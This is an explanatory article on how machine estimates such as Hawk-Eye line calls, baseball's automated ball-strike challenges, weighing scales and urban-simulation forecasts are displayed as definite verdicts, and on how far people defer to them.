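# Machine estimates shown as certain verdicts, and how far people defer to them

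## How a machine estimate becomes a definite verdict

Rendered certainty is the practice of showing a machine's estimate as a definite result, without showing its uncertainty. The result may be a picture, a number or a single word. Tennis spectators see it when the Hawk-Eye ball-tracking system draws a ball in or out. Courts encounter it in software that assesses whose DNA is in a sample, and in programs that label a defendant "high risk". Some of these estimates are wrong. The harm from omitting the uncertainty depends on what people do with the output, especially when it is wrong, and their behavior is hard to measure.

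### From measurement to display

Instruments rarely measure directly what their users want to know. For example, nobody can directly observe the length of a steel gauge block, which workshops use as a standard of length. A person reads a micrometer closed on the block's two ends, and a model that allows for effects such as thermal expansion converts that reading into a length. The example comes from *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), which works to harmonise national rules on measuring instruments.

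OIML divides an inspection into three operations: measuring the property, comparing the result with the requirement, and deciding what to do. For a machine with a screen, it is useful to distinguish four steps. An instrument takes readings, and a model turns them into an estimate. A rule then converts the estimate into a verdict by comparing it with a cut-off, called a threshold. Finally, the screen shows the viewer the verdict, which may be a yes-or-no result, a category or a single figure.

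The error can go unreported at two of these steps, the first of which is the estimate itself. In the standard vocabulary of measurement, maintained by a joint committee of international standards bodies (JCGM, 2012), a result is generally a value together with its uncertainty. But the same entry allows a value alone where the uncertainty is negligible "for some purpose", and adds that this is the common way to report results in many fields. Somebody has to judge whether the uncertainty is negligible for a particular purpose, and a later reader of the value may have a different purpose.

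More often, information about the error is lost when the estimate is compared with a cut-off. The comparison has only two outcomes, so an estimate just over the cut-off gives the same result as one far over it. The engineers may know the error precisely, but users see only the word "over" unless someone adds the error to the display.

A verdict shown without an error range may still take measurement error into account. OIML gives the example of a police radar whose readings have a standard uncertainty of 2 percent, used on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. If the police want to be at least 99.9 percent sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue tickets only for readings of about 107 km/h or higher. A driver who gets a ticket sees no error range, but the 7 km/h margin already allows for error. Moving a threshold makes one kind of wrong verdict less common and the other more common,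 so this margin reduces the number of wrongful tickets but lets some drivers who did 104 km/h go free.

### Two kinds of error

Measurement error is the measured value minus the true or reference value, and it has a random part and a systematic part. JCGM defines them by how they would behave if the same measurement were repeated many times. Random error would vary unpredictably, though its typical size can be estimated, while systematic error would stay constant or change in a predictable way. An operator can correct for a known systematic error, but an unknown one stays in the result.

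Suppose a roadside scale for weighing lorries has no systematic error, and its random errors follow the normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation, their typical size, of 0.4 tonnes. The range from 0.8 tonnes below each reading to 0.8 tonnes above it will contain the true weight in about 95 percent of weighings. This range is a 95 percent confidence interval, a range built by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of cases.

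Now suppose that the scale also reads 0.3 tonnes heavy and nobody has noticed. The interval contains the true weight about 89 percent of the time, which is not much worse. A careful operator then weighs each lorry sixteen times and takes the average. If the random errors are independent, averaging cuts their standard deviation to 0.1 tonnes, and the interval shrinks to 0.2 tonnes on either side. But the interval is still 0.3 tonnes too high, so it now contains the true weight only about 16 percent of the time. The result looks more precise with more data, although its stated precision is much less trustworthy. Showing an error range on the screen would not have helped, because the range would have covered only the random error.

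### How often the verdict is wrong

Suppose the systematic error has been corrected, and an estimate falls a distance d on one side of the threshold. The verdict is wrong if the true value lies on the other side, which takes an error larger than d in the unlucky direction. With normal errors of standard deviation s, and no other information about the case, the chance of that is about

Φ(−d/s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. OIML gives the same formula from the other end, as the probability that an item really is on the side of the limit where its measurement fell.

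Let the legal limit for a lorry be 40 tonnes, and let the scale light up a sign whenever the reading is higher.

| Reading (tonnes) | d (tonnes) | d/s | Chance that the verdict is wrong | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | about 40% | OVERWEIGHT |
| 40.4 | 0.4 | 1 | about 16% | OVERWEIGHT |
| 40.8 | 0.8 | 2 | about 2% | OVERWEIGHT |

The three drivers see the same sign, although one has an excellent case for a second weighing and another has almost none. The sign does not show that the chance of error rises towards 50 percent as the reading approaches the limit.

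The condition about other information matters more than it seems to. Suppose the true weights of lorries on this road are normally distributed around 36 tonnes, with a standard deviation of 2 tonnes. Lorries just under the limit are then more common than lorries just over it, so a reading of 40.1 tonnes is a little more likely to come from a legal lorry that was measured as too heavy than from an overweight one. Bayes' theorem, the rule for combining prior information with a measurement, gives a chance of about 56 percent, instead of 40, that the sign's verdict is wrong.

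The overall error rate also depends on the mix of cases. If few lorries weigh close to 40 tonnes, the scale will give the right verdict nearly every time, and its makers can truthfully advertise this. But that accuracy is an average over easy and hard cases, so it is a poor guide to whether the scale is right about a lorry at 40.1 tonnes, and close cases like this are the ones people are likely to dispute.

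### Present facts and future events

When a lorry is weighed, it is already either over the limit or not, and a better scale would measure its weight more accurately. A forecast is different because the outcome does not exist yet. If a model estimates a person's chance of re-arrest within two years at 30 percent, the output is itself a probability, and no improvement to the model would reveal a hidden yes or no. The outcome does not settle whether the estimate was right either, because a 30 percent chance is compatible with the person being re-arrested or not.

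People can check a model's calibration, which is the agreement between its stated confidence and actual frequency. If the model gives a group of people a 30 percent chance of being arrested, about 30 percent of them should go on to be arrested. Calibration also applies to claims about present facts, so 80 percent of the claims given 80 percent confidence should be true. But a model can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing one person from another, for example by giving everyone the average rate.

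A threshold hides more information when it is applied to a forecast than when it is applied to a weight. If the cut-off for "high risk" is 25 percent, the label hides the probability itself. About 70 of every 100 people at the 30 percent level will not be arrested, yet the label can still be correct for them by its own rule. The label also hides any error in the probability, since the true rate among similar people might be 20 percent or 40 percent. The formula above covers only this error, by giving the chance that the true rate lies on the other side of the cut-off.

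### Measuring what people do with the verdict

Deference means adopting the machine's judgment in place of one's own. It is not a mistake in itself, and a police officer who cannot weigh a lorry by eye should defer to the scale. The two possible mistakes are overreliance, which is accepting the machine's output when it is wrong, and underreliance, which is rejecting it when it is right.

To observe either one, experimenters usually ask for a decision twice. A participant answers alone, sees the machine's answer, and answers again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found that 20 used a sequence like this. It yields two measures. The agreement fraction is how often the final answer matches the machine's. The switch fraction is how often people who disagreed at first switched to the machine's answer. As Raees and Papangelis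 note, neither accounts for whether the machine was right, so researchers who care about that count acceptance of wrong advice and rejection of right advice separately.

Studies count overreliance by different rules, so their rates can't be compared directly. If a participant gets a question wrong, sees the machine give the same wrong answer, and sticks with it, an older convention counts this as overreliance. A newer one excludes the case because the advice changed nothing. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) follows the newer convention. It looks only at cases where the person and the machine disagreed at first, and measures overreliance as the share of the machine's wrong answers in those cases to which people switched. Some experiments never collect a first answer, and for these *Beyond AI advice* (2026) infers acceptance from a control group without AI. If 40 percent of unaided people disagree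 with the machine on a case and only 30 percent of advised people do, then an estimated quarter of the people who would have disagreed accepted the advice.

Measured rates of deference to wrong AI advice can be quite low. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help. Wrong advice misled people in 1.7 percent of the cases where they had started out right, while they missed 3.9 percent of their opportunities for help, so underreliance was more common than overreliance. But overreliance rose above 10 percent when two AI systems agreed on the same wrong answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week gap, with an AI's estimate in view. Bad advice overturned a correct first judgment at a rate of about 7 percent, but overall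 performance improved.

For numerical answers like these, researchers can measure how far people move as well as whether they move:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

A score of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. The score is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero. Scores fall below 0 when people move away from the advice and rise above 1 when they overshoot it. Researchers often clip these scores to 0 or 1, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that clipping may hide the true size of the effect.

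In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) used the measure in an experiment where 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then all saw the same advice, 163 pounds. The average score was 0.45 among participants told that the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 among those told that it came from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would score 0.45 by moving to 152, which covers 9 of the 20 pounds between the first guess and the advice.

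The man weighed 164 pounds, so the advice was almost perfect, and moving further towards it brought people closer to the truth. The gap therefore does not by itself show overreliance on algorithms. If the advice had been 120 pounds, the same score of 0.45 would have been a serious mistake. Agreement can rise because people are following good advice, bad advice, or both, and we can't tell which from the total.

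*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw only its overall advice, while others also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, a written explanation, or all of these. People who saw the separate assessments or the written explanations followed the overall advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, but were no better at telling when to follow it. The extra agreement probably helped more often than it hurt because the AI was usually right, but with a worse AI it would have done more harm than good.

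A fair test therefore needs a standard for good use of the machine. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), Guo, Wu and colleagues propose comparing people's results with the best anyone could do by combining the human's own predictions with the machine's, and with the results of using either one alone. By that standard, a person who always agrees with a scale that is nearly always right may be doing very well.

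Critics of showing machine estimates as definite verdicts argue that it misleads people into deferring to the machine when they should doubt it. Defenders reply that a definite verdict is often the right thing to show, because somebody has to decide and a well-chosen threshold can allow for error in advance. Others think the display matters less than critics suppose, and that people follow or discount a machine mostly for other reasons.

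## The case that definite displays mislead: ball tracking and city planning

Critics of definite displays worry about pictures because people can easily mistake a picture of an event for a recording of it. In *You cannot be serious!* (2008), Harry Collins and Robert Evans, two sociologists at Cardiff University, argued that Hawk-Eye replays in tennis and cricket could lead viewers to overestimate how conclusively a machine can settle a dispute.

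Collins and Evans did not object to the machine itself, which Collins called "a great idea and a great machine" in *Professors Say Public Needs to Know Sports Dispute Technology Not Perfect* (Lippe and Kerschbaumer, 2008). They worried about the lesson viewers might take from it. Most people will never master the technical details of nuclear safety or vaccines, but they can learn how science works in general, including that every measurement has some error and that a sensible decision can still turn out wrong. Collins and Evans thought sport was a good place to learn this, because people with little training in mathematics often become good at statistics when they care about the outcome, as gamblers and some sports fans do. If the replay leaves out the error, viewers lose that chance, and they may come to expect equally definite answers from other machines.

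### From camera frames to an animation

Hawk-Eye starts with video from several cameras around the court. The tennis version that Scientific American's *Working Knowledge* described in 2007 used ten. Software picks out the pixels that show the ball in each frame. One camera gives only the ball's direction, so the software combines two or more views to calculate its position in three dimensions. This calculation requires the exact positions of the cameras. Madeley's *Calibrating Hawk-Eye* describes how engineers at the Oval cricket ground in London survey each camera before a match, measuring angles and distances from the spot where the middle stump stands.

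This gives a series of separate positions with gaps between them. Collins and Evans assumed a rate of 120 frames per second, which a cricket website had reported in 2004. At that rate, a tennis ball travelling at 150 mph covers more than half a metre between frames. The software therefore fits a path to the positions and uses it to calculate where the ball touched the ground. According to Madeley, cricket's cameras now record 300 frames per second, which shortens the gaps but does not eliminate them.

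The software also has to estimate where the line is. Collins and Evans drew on a 2003 engineering paper about the tennis system. As they understood it, the software found the centre of each painted line in the video, and they guessed that it then added half the line's width to get the edge. In a long shot, the ball could occupy as few as two pixels. When a player hit the ball just after the bounce, its upward flight was often too short to track, so the program inserted an estimated path.

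The finished animation shows none of this. It shows a smooth ball landing beside a line with a perfectly sharp edge. Tennis balls are furry, and, as Collins and Evans pointed out, paint on grass has no edge that is exact to a millimetre. They also thought television made the confusion more likely. Cricket commentators discussed what Hawk-Eye showed as though it were exactly what would have happened. During the 2008 Australian Open, broadcasters showed no ordinary replay when Hawk-Eye decided a call, so viewers had nothing to compare the animation with.

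It is harder to say whether many viewers were confused, because Collins and Evans ran no survey or experiment. Their only direct evidence is that they had met university professors with strong technical backgrounds in science who did not realise that the "replays" were computer reconstructions. Industry language gives their worry some support. As late as 2025, the trade magazine FEED wrote that sensor systems can determine "with certainty" whether a ball landed on the line. But after the 2007 Wimbledon final, readers commenting on newspaper websites asked, unprompted, whether a machine could really locate a fast ball to the nearest millimetre. These anecdotes suggest that some people misread the animation and others questioned its precision, but they don't show how common each reaction was.

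### The 2007 Wimbledon final

The readers were reacting to a call in the fourth set of the men's final. Rafael Nadal hit a ball deep, an official called it out, and Nadal challenged. The Hawk-Eye animation showed the ball touching the baseline, and the umpire, Carlos Ramos, accepted it. This gave Nadal a chance to break Roger Federer's serve, and he did, taking a 3–0 lead. Federer asked Ramos to switch the machine off and complained that it was "killing me". Ramos declined, although he seemed to suggest that he too had thought the ball was long.

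Hawk-Eye Innovations, the company behind the system, said the ball was in by 1 mm. It gave the system's mean error as 3.6 mm but did not say how the errors were distributed. Collins and Evans calculated that if the errors followed the normal distribution and had no systematic part, the standard deviation would be about 1.25 times the mean error, or 4.5 mm. About 95 percent of the errors would be within 9 mm, and 99 percent within 11.7 mm.

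Collins and Evans concluded only that a mistake was clearly possible, but their figures allow a more definite answer. With the ball 1 mm inside the edge and a standard deviation of 4.5 mm, the formula for the chance of a wrong verdict gives

Φ(−1/4.5) ≈ 0.41

or roughly a 41 percent chance that the ball was out. The exact standard deviation hardly matters. If it were 3 mm the chance would be 37 percent, and if it were 6 mm it would be 43 percent, because 1 mm is small beside any of these errors. Hawk-Eye Innovations wrote on its own website that it could not prove conclusively that the ball was in, only that this was likely. The crowd simply saw a ball on the line.

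The 41 percent figure doesn't take into account the official's judgment that the ball landed out. If officials are twice as likely to call "out" when a ball just misses the line as when it just touches it, the chance that Nadal's ball was out rises to about 58 percent. Hawk-Eye Innovations argued that the official's view was weaker evidence than that. It published stills from a high-speed camera showing that a fast ball can touch the line, skid, and leave the ground well beyond it, so that it looks out. If people see such balls as out whether or not they touched the line, the official's call is not evidence, and the figure stays at 41 percent.

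Four months earlier, at a match in Dubai, Mikhail Youzhny challenged an "out" call on one of his own shots, and Hawk-Eye showed the ball on the line. This time the ball had left a visible mark on the court. Nadal, again the opponent, thought the mark was outside the line, and so did the umpire and even Youzhny. The call still went Youzhny's way, because the rules required officials to accept the Hawk-Eye result. All three acted on a verdict that had not persuaded any of them, so it is risky to infer from people's compliance that a display has misled them.

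Calls as close as the one at Wimbledon were a minority even among challenges. George Mather, a psychologist at the University of Sussex who had analysed 1,380 challenges, told Collins and Evans that by Hawk-Eye's measurements about 13 percent of the balls landed within 5 mm of the line and 25 percent within 10 mm. If the errors are normally distributed and the bounces are spread evenly within those bands, Hawk-Eye would get about one challenge in twenty wrong. People did much worse. Hawk-Eye's inventor, Paul Hawkins, told Scientific American that it overturned 33 to 40 percent of challenged calls. *Taking the tantrums out of tennis* (Times Higher Education, 2008) reported Mather's finding that players and line judges locate a bounce only to within a few centimetres. The critics can therefore accept that Hawk-Eye judges better than people and still object that viewers cannot tell its doubtful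 calls from its good ones.

### The tennis federation's test

The International Tennis Federation (ITF) approved Hawk-Eye after comparing its measurements with those of very high-speed cameras. The ITF's rules required a 100 percent success rate on in-or-out decisions "with a tolerance of ± 5 mm". This puzzled Collins and Evans, because it seemed to allow a ball 5 mm out to be called in. An ITF spokesman explained to them that a system had to get every decision right unless the ball landed within 5 mm of the line's outside edge. Inside that zone it could be wrong, as long as it placed the ball no more than 10 mm from its true position. If a ball landed 4 mm out and the system showed it 2 mm in, the verdict was wrong but acceptable. If the system showed the same ball 8 mm in, it failed.

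A full evaluation used at least 80 bounces, normally 100 to 120, and about a tenth of them landed within 5 mm of the line. A passing test therefore included only about ten bounces as close as the one at Wimbledon, and the rules allowed wrong decisions on those bounces. The test was good evidence that Hawk-Eye rarely made large mistakes, but it revealed little about the calls that players dispute most. The ITF spokesman agreed that the system could make the wrong call when a ball landed close enough to the edge.

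### What Collins and Evans wanted instead

Collins and Evans first asked for tests that measured how the errors varied with the ball's speed and the type of shot, and they wanted the results published. They suspected that errors were larger in the ball's direction of travel, the direction that matters when a player drives the ball at the baseline.

Broadcasters could then show the error on the screen, either as a circle around the ball, perhaps stretched into an oval for fast shots, or as a percentage. For the Wimbledon call, assuming normally distributed errors, the circle would have extended 9 mm beyond the ball, mostly because of uncertainty about the ball's position, and the probability of "in" would have been about 59 percent. Commentators could describe one Hawk-Eye call as 99.9 percent certain and another as only 90 percent. Collins and Evans also wanted every simulation to carry a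 "health warning" that it was not a recording. They thought this might even be worth requiring by law, since computer graphics would soon look as real as live television.

Tennis would still need a way to decide doubtful calls. Collins and Evans suggested that when confidence falls below a set level, say 99 percent, the sport could always favour one side, choose at random, replay the point or leave the decision to the umpire. If the system's error has a standard deviation of 4.5 mm, confidence would fall below 99 percent for any ball within about 10.5 mm of the line's edge. By Mather's count, about a quarter of all challenges are that close, which would mean a lot of replayed points. A lower cut-off would mean fewer replays but let more wrong calls stand.

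Collins and Evans's most surprising proposal was the Automated Decision Principle, which says that machines should reduce random error but copy the systematic errors that human officials have always made. If a fast ball skids off the back of the line and everyone sees it as out, the machine should call it out too. On this principle, Nadal's ball was out even if it landed 1 mm in. They wanted new technology to change the game as little as possible, so that top players and club players would follow the same rules in practice and decisions would match what spectators saw.

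This is hard to defend to a player whose ball touched the line, and it does not follow from the complaint about the display. A broadcaster could add an error circle while the sport went on correcting all kinds of human mistakes. Collins and Evans also recognised that a sport could instead define "in" as whatever Hawk-Eye shows. Cricket already does something similar with the bails, the two small sticks that rest on top of the wicket. The ball counts as having broken the wicket only if a bail falls, and when a ball brushes the wicket without dislodging one, people call it bad luck rather than calling the bails inaccurate. Collins and Evans objected to treating Hawk-Eye this way because they thought it would change how people play.

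### Hawk-Eye's reply

Hawkins answered in the local press two days before Wimbledon began in 2008. "Anyone living in the sane world would say Hawk-Eye is sufficiently accurate," he told This Is Hampshire. He said that no system has zero error and that at some point somebody has to make a decision. He added that the Cardiff researchers had never seen the device tested and had received no input from him, and he attributed their findings to a disagreement with him. Collins replied that he had asked Hawkins for help and Hawkins had declined.

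Stuart Miller, the ITF's head of science and technology, took a milder position. He accepted that every measuring device has some error. He told Lippe and Kerschbaumer that he supported educating the public about science, but he was not convinced that Hawk-Eye should be used for it.

The technical part of the dispute was about the Cardiff researchers' use of the normal distribution to model Hawk-Eye's errors. According to Popular Science's *How Accurate Is Hawk-Eye, Tennis's Ball-Caller?*, the company said that its errors did not follow that distribution. The researchers answered that they could use nothing better unless the company released more information, which it did not do.

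The company was probably right about large errors, and very large ones are likely to be rarer than Collins and Evans assumed. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4.5 mm puts about 2.6 percent of errors beyond the ITF's 10 mm limit, so a system with such errors would have only about a 7 percent chance of getting through 100 test bounces without exceeding it. Hawk-Eye did get through, and the 3.6 mm average came from the ITF's own testing, according to This Is Hampshire. But this makes little difference to the Wimbledon call. If the errors were spread evenly up to 7.2 mm in either direction, they would still average 3.6 mm and never exceed the limit, and the chance that Nadal's ball was out would be 43 percent.

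Hawkins also said that Hawk-Eye had never made an incorrect call in thousands of tests. Without the data, outsiders could not check how many of those balls had landed within a few millimetres of the line, or whether a wrong call inside the ITF's tolerance counted as incorrect. He was more cautious with Lippe and Kerschbaumer, claiming only "a very high percentage" of correct calls.

In an interview that Wisden reported during England's 2024 cricket tour of India, Hawkins described a practice that fits the critics' account. Tennis animations sometimes place a ball at 0 mm, exactly on the boundary between in and out. The company then moves the mark so that a ball 0 mm in appears 1 mm in. Hawkins called this "just a presentation thing" that makes the decision clearer and stops it becoming a talking point. The verdict stays the same, but the closest calls look slightly less close than the system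 measured them to be.

### Cricket and "umpire's call"

Cricket uses the same technology for a harder problem. The batter stands in front of a wicket, three upright stumps with bails on top, and is out if the bowler's ball hits it. To stop batters from blocking the wicket with their legs, the leg-before-wicket (lbw) rule says that a batter can be out if the ball strikes the leg and would otherwise have hit the wicket. The umpire has to judge where the ball would have gone if the leg had not stopped it, and the software estimates this by extending the ball's path beyond the point of impact.

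According to the Mail & Guardian, the former Australian fast bowler Dennis Lillee objected that Hawk-Eye cannot tell if a ball will skid or hit a crack in the ground. Hawkins replied that the cameras follow the ball after it bounces, so the measured path already includes the effect of any crack. The system needed one to two feet of flight after the bounce, and the company did not offer a replay when there was less. Hawkins put the accuracy at about 5 mm in most cases and within 20 mm even when the ball hit the leg soon after bouncing. The 5 mm figure matched tests in which the company bowled thousands of balls from a machine, cut the video about two metres before the stumps, and compared the predictions with where the balls hit.

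In international cricket, a player who disagrees with an lbw decision can ask for a review. A third umpire checks that the delivery was legal and that the ball did not touch the bat first. Ball tracking then settles three points:

1. Where the ball bounced. If it bounced outside the line of the leg stump, the stump on the side nearer the batter's legs, the batter is not out.
2. Where the ball struck the batter. If it struck outside the line of the off stump, on the other side, a batter who was trying to hit the ball is not out. If the ball was partly in line, but by less than half its width, the result is "umpire's call".
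3. Where the ball was going. If the projected path misses the wicket, the batter is not out. If at least half the ball would have hit, the result is "hitting". If less than half would have hit, the result is again "umpire's call".

"Umpire's call" means the original decision stands on that point. If the only doubt is over a ball that would have clipped the leg stump, the batter is out only if the umpire first said "out".

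Collins and Evans like this arrangement. Their second paper, published in 2012 and subtitled "why cricket uses Hawk-Eye well and tennis uses it badly", compares how the two sports convey uncertainty to spectators, according to its abstract on Cardiff University's *Hawk Eye Debate* page. Collins gave a fuller reason in Cardiff University's *Bad call* (2016), when he and Evans published a book on the subject with Christopher Higgins. He said cricket recognises that tracking has "a region of uncertainty", and so it uses the technology to support umpires instead of overruling them.

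Hawkins gives a different account of where the region came from. In the interview that Wisden reported, he said umpires opposed the review system because they did not want television to show that they were wrong. Cricket's governing body therefore based the original "umpire's call" areas on the margin of error it already allowed when grading umpires' decisions. It also wanted to preserve the feel of the game, in which umpires traditionally gave the batter the benefit of the doubt on balls that would only have clipped a stump. Hawkins says tracking is "a lot, lot more accurate" than the size of the area, and he thinks a sport starting from scratch would probably not need such an area.

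The dimensions support him. A cricket ball is about 72 mm wide, so the "umpire's call" area covers up to 36 mm of overlap between the ball and the wicket. If the projected overlap is 30 mm, an error of 5 mm or even 20 mm would not make the ball miss, yet the screen still shows "umpire's call". The area also lies on only one side of the edge. When the projection misses the wicket by 1 mm, the display shows "missing" and an "out" decision is overturned, although the chance of a hit may be close to half. A display based on the error alone would extend equally in both directions and would widen when the software projected the ball further. Viewers who take "umpire's call" to mean that the machine cannot tell are therefore mistaken. Cricket's system is closer to the Automated Decision Principle, since it keeps an old human habit of judgment and corrects the bigger mistakes.

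Players object to "umpire's call" for a simpler reason. The England captain Ben Stokes, who called for its abolition during the 2024 tour, said, "If the ball is hitting the stumps, it is hitting the stumps." To Stokes, the picture of a ball striking the wicket settled the matter, so the result should not depend on the umpire's first decision. Collins and Evans feared people would read such animations in roughly this way, although Hawkins, who knows the system's error well, agrees with Stokes that most of these balls really were hitting.

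Stokes complained that his teammate Zak Crawley had been given out on "umpire's call" although the graphic on the screen showed the ball missing the wicket. Wisden attributed the mismatch to a graphical error. Later in the series, Joe Root was given out after the tracking showed that the ball had bounced only just in line, and the former England captain Michael Vaughan asked for greater transparency (Firstpost, *Michael Vaughan responds after Hawk-Eye creator slams former England captain's comments*, 2024). Virtual Eye, a rival tracking company, admitted in its *Response to Hawkins Open Letter* that an operator's mistake had put the wrong wording on one review, though it had not changed the result. An error circle would not have warned viewers about the graphical error or the operator's mistake, because it covers only random error.

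### Artificial certainty in city planning

Unlike spectators at a tennis match, the people who look at the machine's output in city planning help decide what to do. Since 1962, US law has required every urban area with more than 50,000 people to have an organisation that plans its transport over the long term. *Knowing Enough to Be Dangerous* (Leonardi and Leavell, 2026) compares two of these organisations in the western states, which it calls Ocean and Mountain. Both had adopted UrbanSim, a program that simulates how an area might develop over twenty years. It models where households choose to live, what developers build, how land prices change and how people travel, and produces results for individual plots of land.

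Leonardi and Leavell's study draws on 110 interviews and more than 72 hours of observation, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026). They use "artificial certainty" to mean the illusion that a complex future is definitely knowable. The researchers asked how planners' choices help turn rendered certainty, a property of the display, into artificial certainty, a belief in the audience. UrbanSim did little to help planners avoid this, because it drew highly speculative scenarios with the same polish as its more reliable predictions.

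Planners at Ocean showed the public polished three-dimensional graphics, emphasised how detailed the data were and how sophisticated the methods, and spoke of what "will happen". People became emotionally immersed in these scenes and began to treat them as the future itself. They saw no need for anyone to interpret a future they could apparently see for themselves. This marginalised the planners, who had probably expected the technology to strengthen their position.

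Mountain's planners also used UrbanSim, but more sparingly and alongside other tools. They presented ordinary charts and graphs with limited detail. They involved the public less in the modelling and kept it separate from discussions of what residents wanted for the region. People there continued to see the model as an abstraction, and the planners kept their authority. The planners were sparing partly out of caution about the future, but one of Mountain's modellers also explained that policymakers who get too many technical details will "skim it and trash it".

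This is better evidence about audiences than Collins and Evans had, because the researchers watched planners use the technology and interviewed people about it. It also suggests a kind of deference that experiments with a single adviser would miss. Ocean's public accepted the future shown in the picture and stopped listening to the experts who could have explained the picture's limits, rather than simply trusting experts too much.

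The comparison cannot show that the graphics caused this. Ocean and Mountain differed in their pictures, their language and how far the public took part in the modelling, and two regions will also differ in ways unrelated to software. Someone who spends months helping to build a scenario may become attached to it even if it appears as a plain bar chart. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give similar audiences the same forecast and role, and change only the display.

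Leonardi and Leavell see the planners' authority as a safeguard, because experts who keep it can keep uncertainty in the discussion. But planners can keep their authority and still be wrong, and restricting the public's access to a model can protect experts from useful criticism as well as from misplaced certainty. The forecasts run twenty years ahead, so no one will know for a long time which region planned better.

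## The case for a definite verdict

Defenders of definite verdicts start from the need for a final answer, since a baseball game can't continue until somebody has ruled on the last pitch. They accept that machines make errors, but say these are much smaller than a human official's and that a machine isn't biased towards particular players. Some go further and argue that a sport can write its rules so that the machine's reading defines what counts as "in" or as a strike, which would leave no error to show.

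These systems exist because people make mistakes. Hawkins designed Hawk-Eye after fuming over a bad call in a cricket match he played in the 1990s, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Algorithms Take the Field* (2025). Major League Baseball (MLB), the top league in the United States and Canada, now uses his cameras to review its umpires' calls, and its first season of reviews provides a detailed test of the defence.

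### Baseball's challenge system

When a baseball batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire behind home plate calls a strike if the pitch passed through the strike zone, an area above the plate, and a "ball" if it missed. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base. Umpires get about 94 percent of these calls right, according to *Looking ahead to MLB's new Ball-Strike Challenge System* (2026).

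Since 2026, players have been able to challenge a call through the Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) system. Only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge, by tapping his hat or helmet straight after the pitch. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. Twelve Hawk-Eye cameras have already tracked the pitch, and the stadium's screen plays an animation of its path that pauses at the plate. If the animation shows a strike, the umpire must call a strike (NBC Sports, *MLB's new ABS challenge system explained*, 2025). In a spring 2025 trial, challenges took 13.8 seconds on average.

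The ABS zone is a flat rectangle, 17 inches wide, above the middle of the plate. Its top edge is at 53.5 percent of the batter's height and its bottom edge at 27 percent, so for a six-foot batter the zone runs from about 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground. The pitch is a strike if any part of the ball touches the rectangle. Independent testers measure the players, and MLB certifies each official height.

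Players made 10,557 challenges in the first season, or 4.35 per game, and 5,686 of them (54 percent) succeeded, according to Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Players challenge only the calls they think are wrong, so this success rate is not the umpires' overall error rate. It doesn't measure the cameras' accuracy either, because the cameras decide which challenges succeed.

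### How often a close call is wrong

MLB puts the system's margin of error at about one-sixth of an inch, or 4 mm. When NBC Sports described the system in September 2025, the latest report was that the league had acknowledged a margin of error but had not told players how large it was. In March 2026, league officials told The Athletic that the median error in that spring's practice games was about 0.16 inch, and that the league was 95 percent confident a reading would be within 0.39 inch of the pitch's true position.

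The system's median error is almost the same as the published margin of error, so about half of its errors are larger than that margin. The term "margin of error" usually suggests a limit that errors rarely exceed.

The screen shows how far a pitch missed or caught the zone, to a tenth of an inch. Viewers can therefore see which calls are close, which is more than a bare "strike" would give them, but they see nothing to compare the distance with. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 inch, 95 percent of them fall within 0.39 inch, as the league reported. The chance that a pitch shown 0.1 inch outside the zone was really a strike is then

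Φ(−0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.31

or about 31 percent. At 0.2 inch it falls to 16 percent, and at 0.3 inch to 7 percent. The median error suggests a slightly larger standard deviation, about 0.24 inch, which would raise the first figure to 34 percent.

Distances like these decided several early challenges. Seattle's Randy Arozarena was so sure a pitch had missed the zone that he took off his shin and elbow guards and jogged towards first base during his challenge. The screen showed a miss of 0.2 inch. Passan (2026), in *MLB 2026*, compared this to a no-look pass. There was still roughly a one-in-six chance that the umpire had been right.

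Passan also counted the close calls. Players made 175 challenges in the first 47 games, and 94 succeeded. Twelve of the challenged pitches were within the stated margin, and 42, including those twelve, were within half an inch. If the pitches were spread evenly within those bands and the standard deviation was 0.2 inch, the system probably got about six of the 175 wrong, while by its readings the umpires got 94 wrong. Even with a generous allowance for the machine's errors, the defenders are right that it is far more accurate than people on disputed pitches.

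This estimate leaves out systematic error, which in baseball can come from mismeasuring a batter's height. If a tester overstates the height by one inch, the top of the batter's strike zone rises by more than half an inch for every pitch he faces, which is well beyond the cameras' usual error. When MLB measured players again in 2026, more than half of the hitters on opening-day rosters were at least an inch shorter than their previous listed heights.

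### Why the league allows no margin

The police allowed a margin on their radar readings to avoid wrongful tickets. Baseball has no similar reason to favour one side, because a wrong strike hurts the batter about as much as a wrong "ball" hurts the pitcher. When two mistakes are equally bad, an official makes the fewest by following the reading every time, even when it is only 51 percent likely to be right. Adding "69 percent likely to be outside" to the screen would inform the crowd, but the umpire should still make the same call.

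MLB could instead let the umpire's decision stand when a pitch is within the margin, much as cricket does with "umpire's call". That would reduce mistakes only if umpires were more accurate than the cameras on those pitches. With a standard deviation of 0.2 inch, camera readings within a sixth of an inch of the edge are right about 66 percent of the time. Umpires are unlikely to match that. Posnanski argues in *More Thoughts on ABS and Accuracy* that they are guessing on the closest pitches, because nobody can see a difference of a millimetre. Challenged calls are also a selected group, since somebody very near the pitch thought the umpire had missed it.

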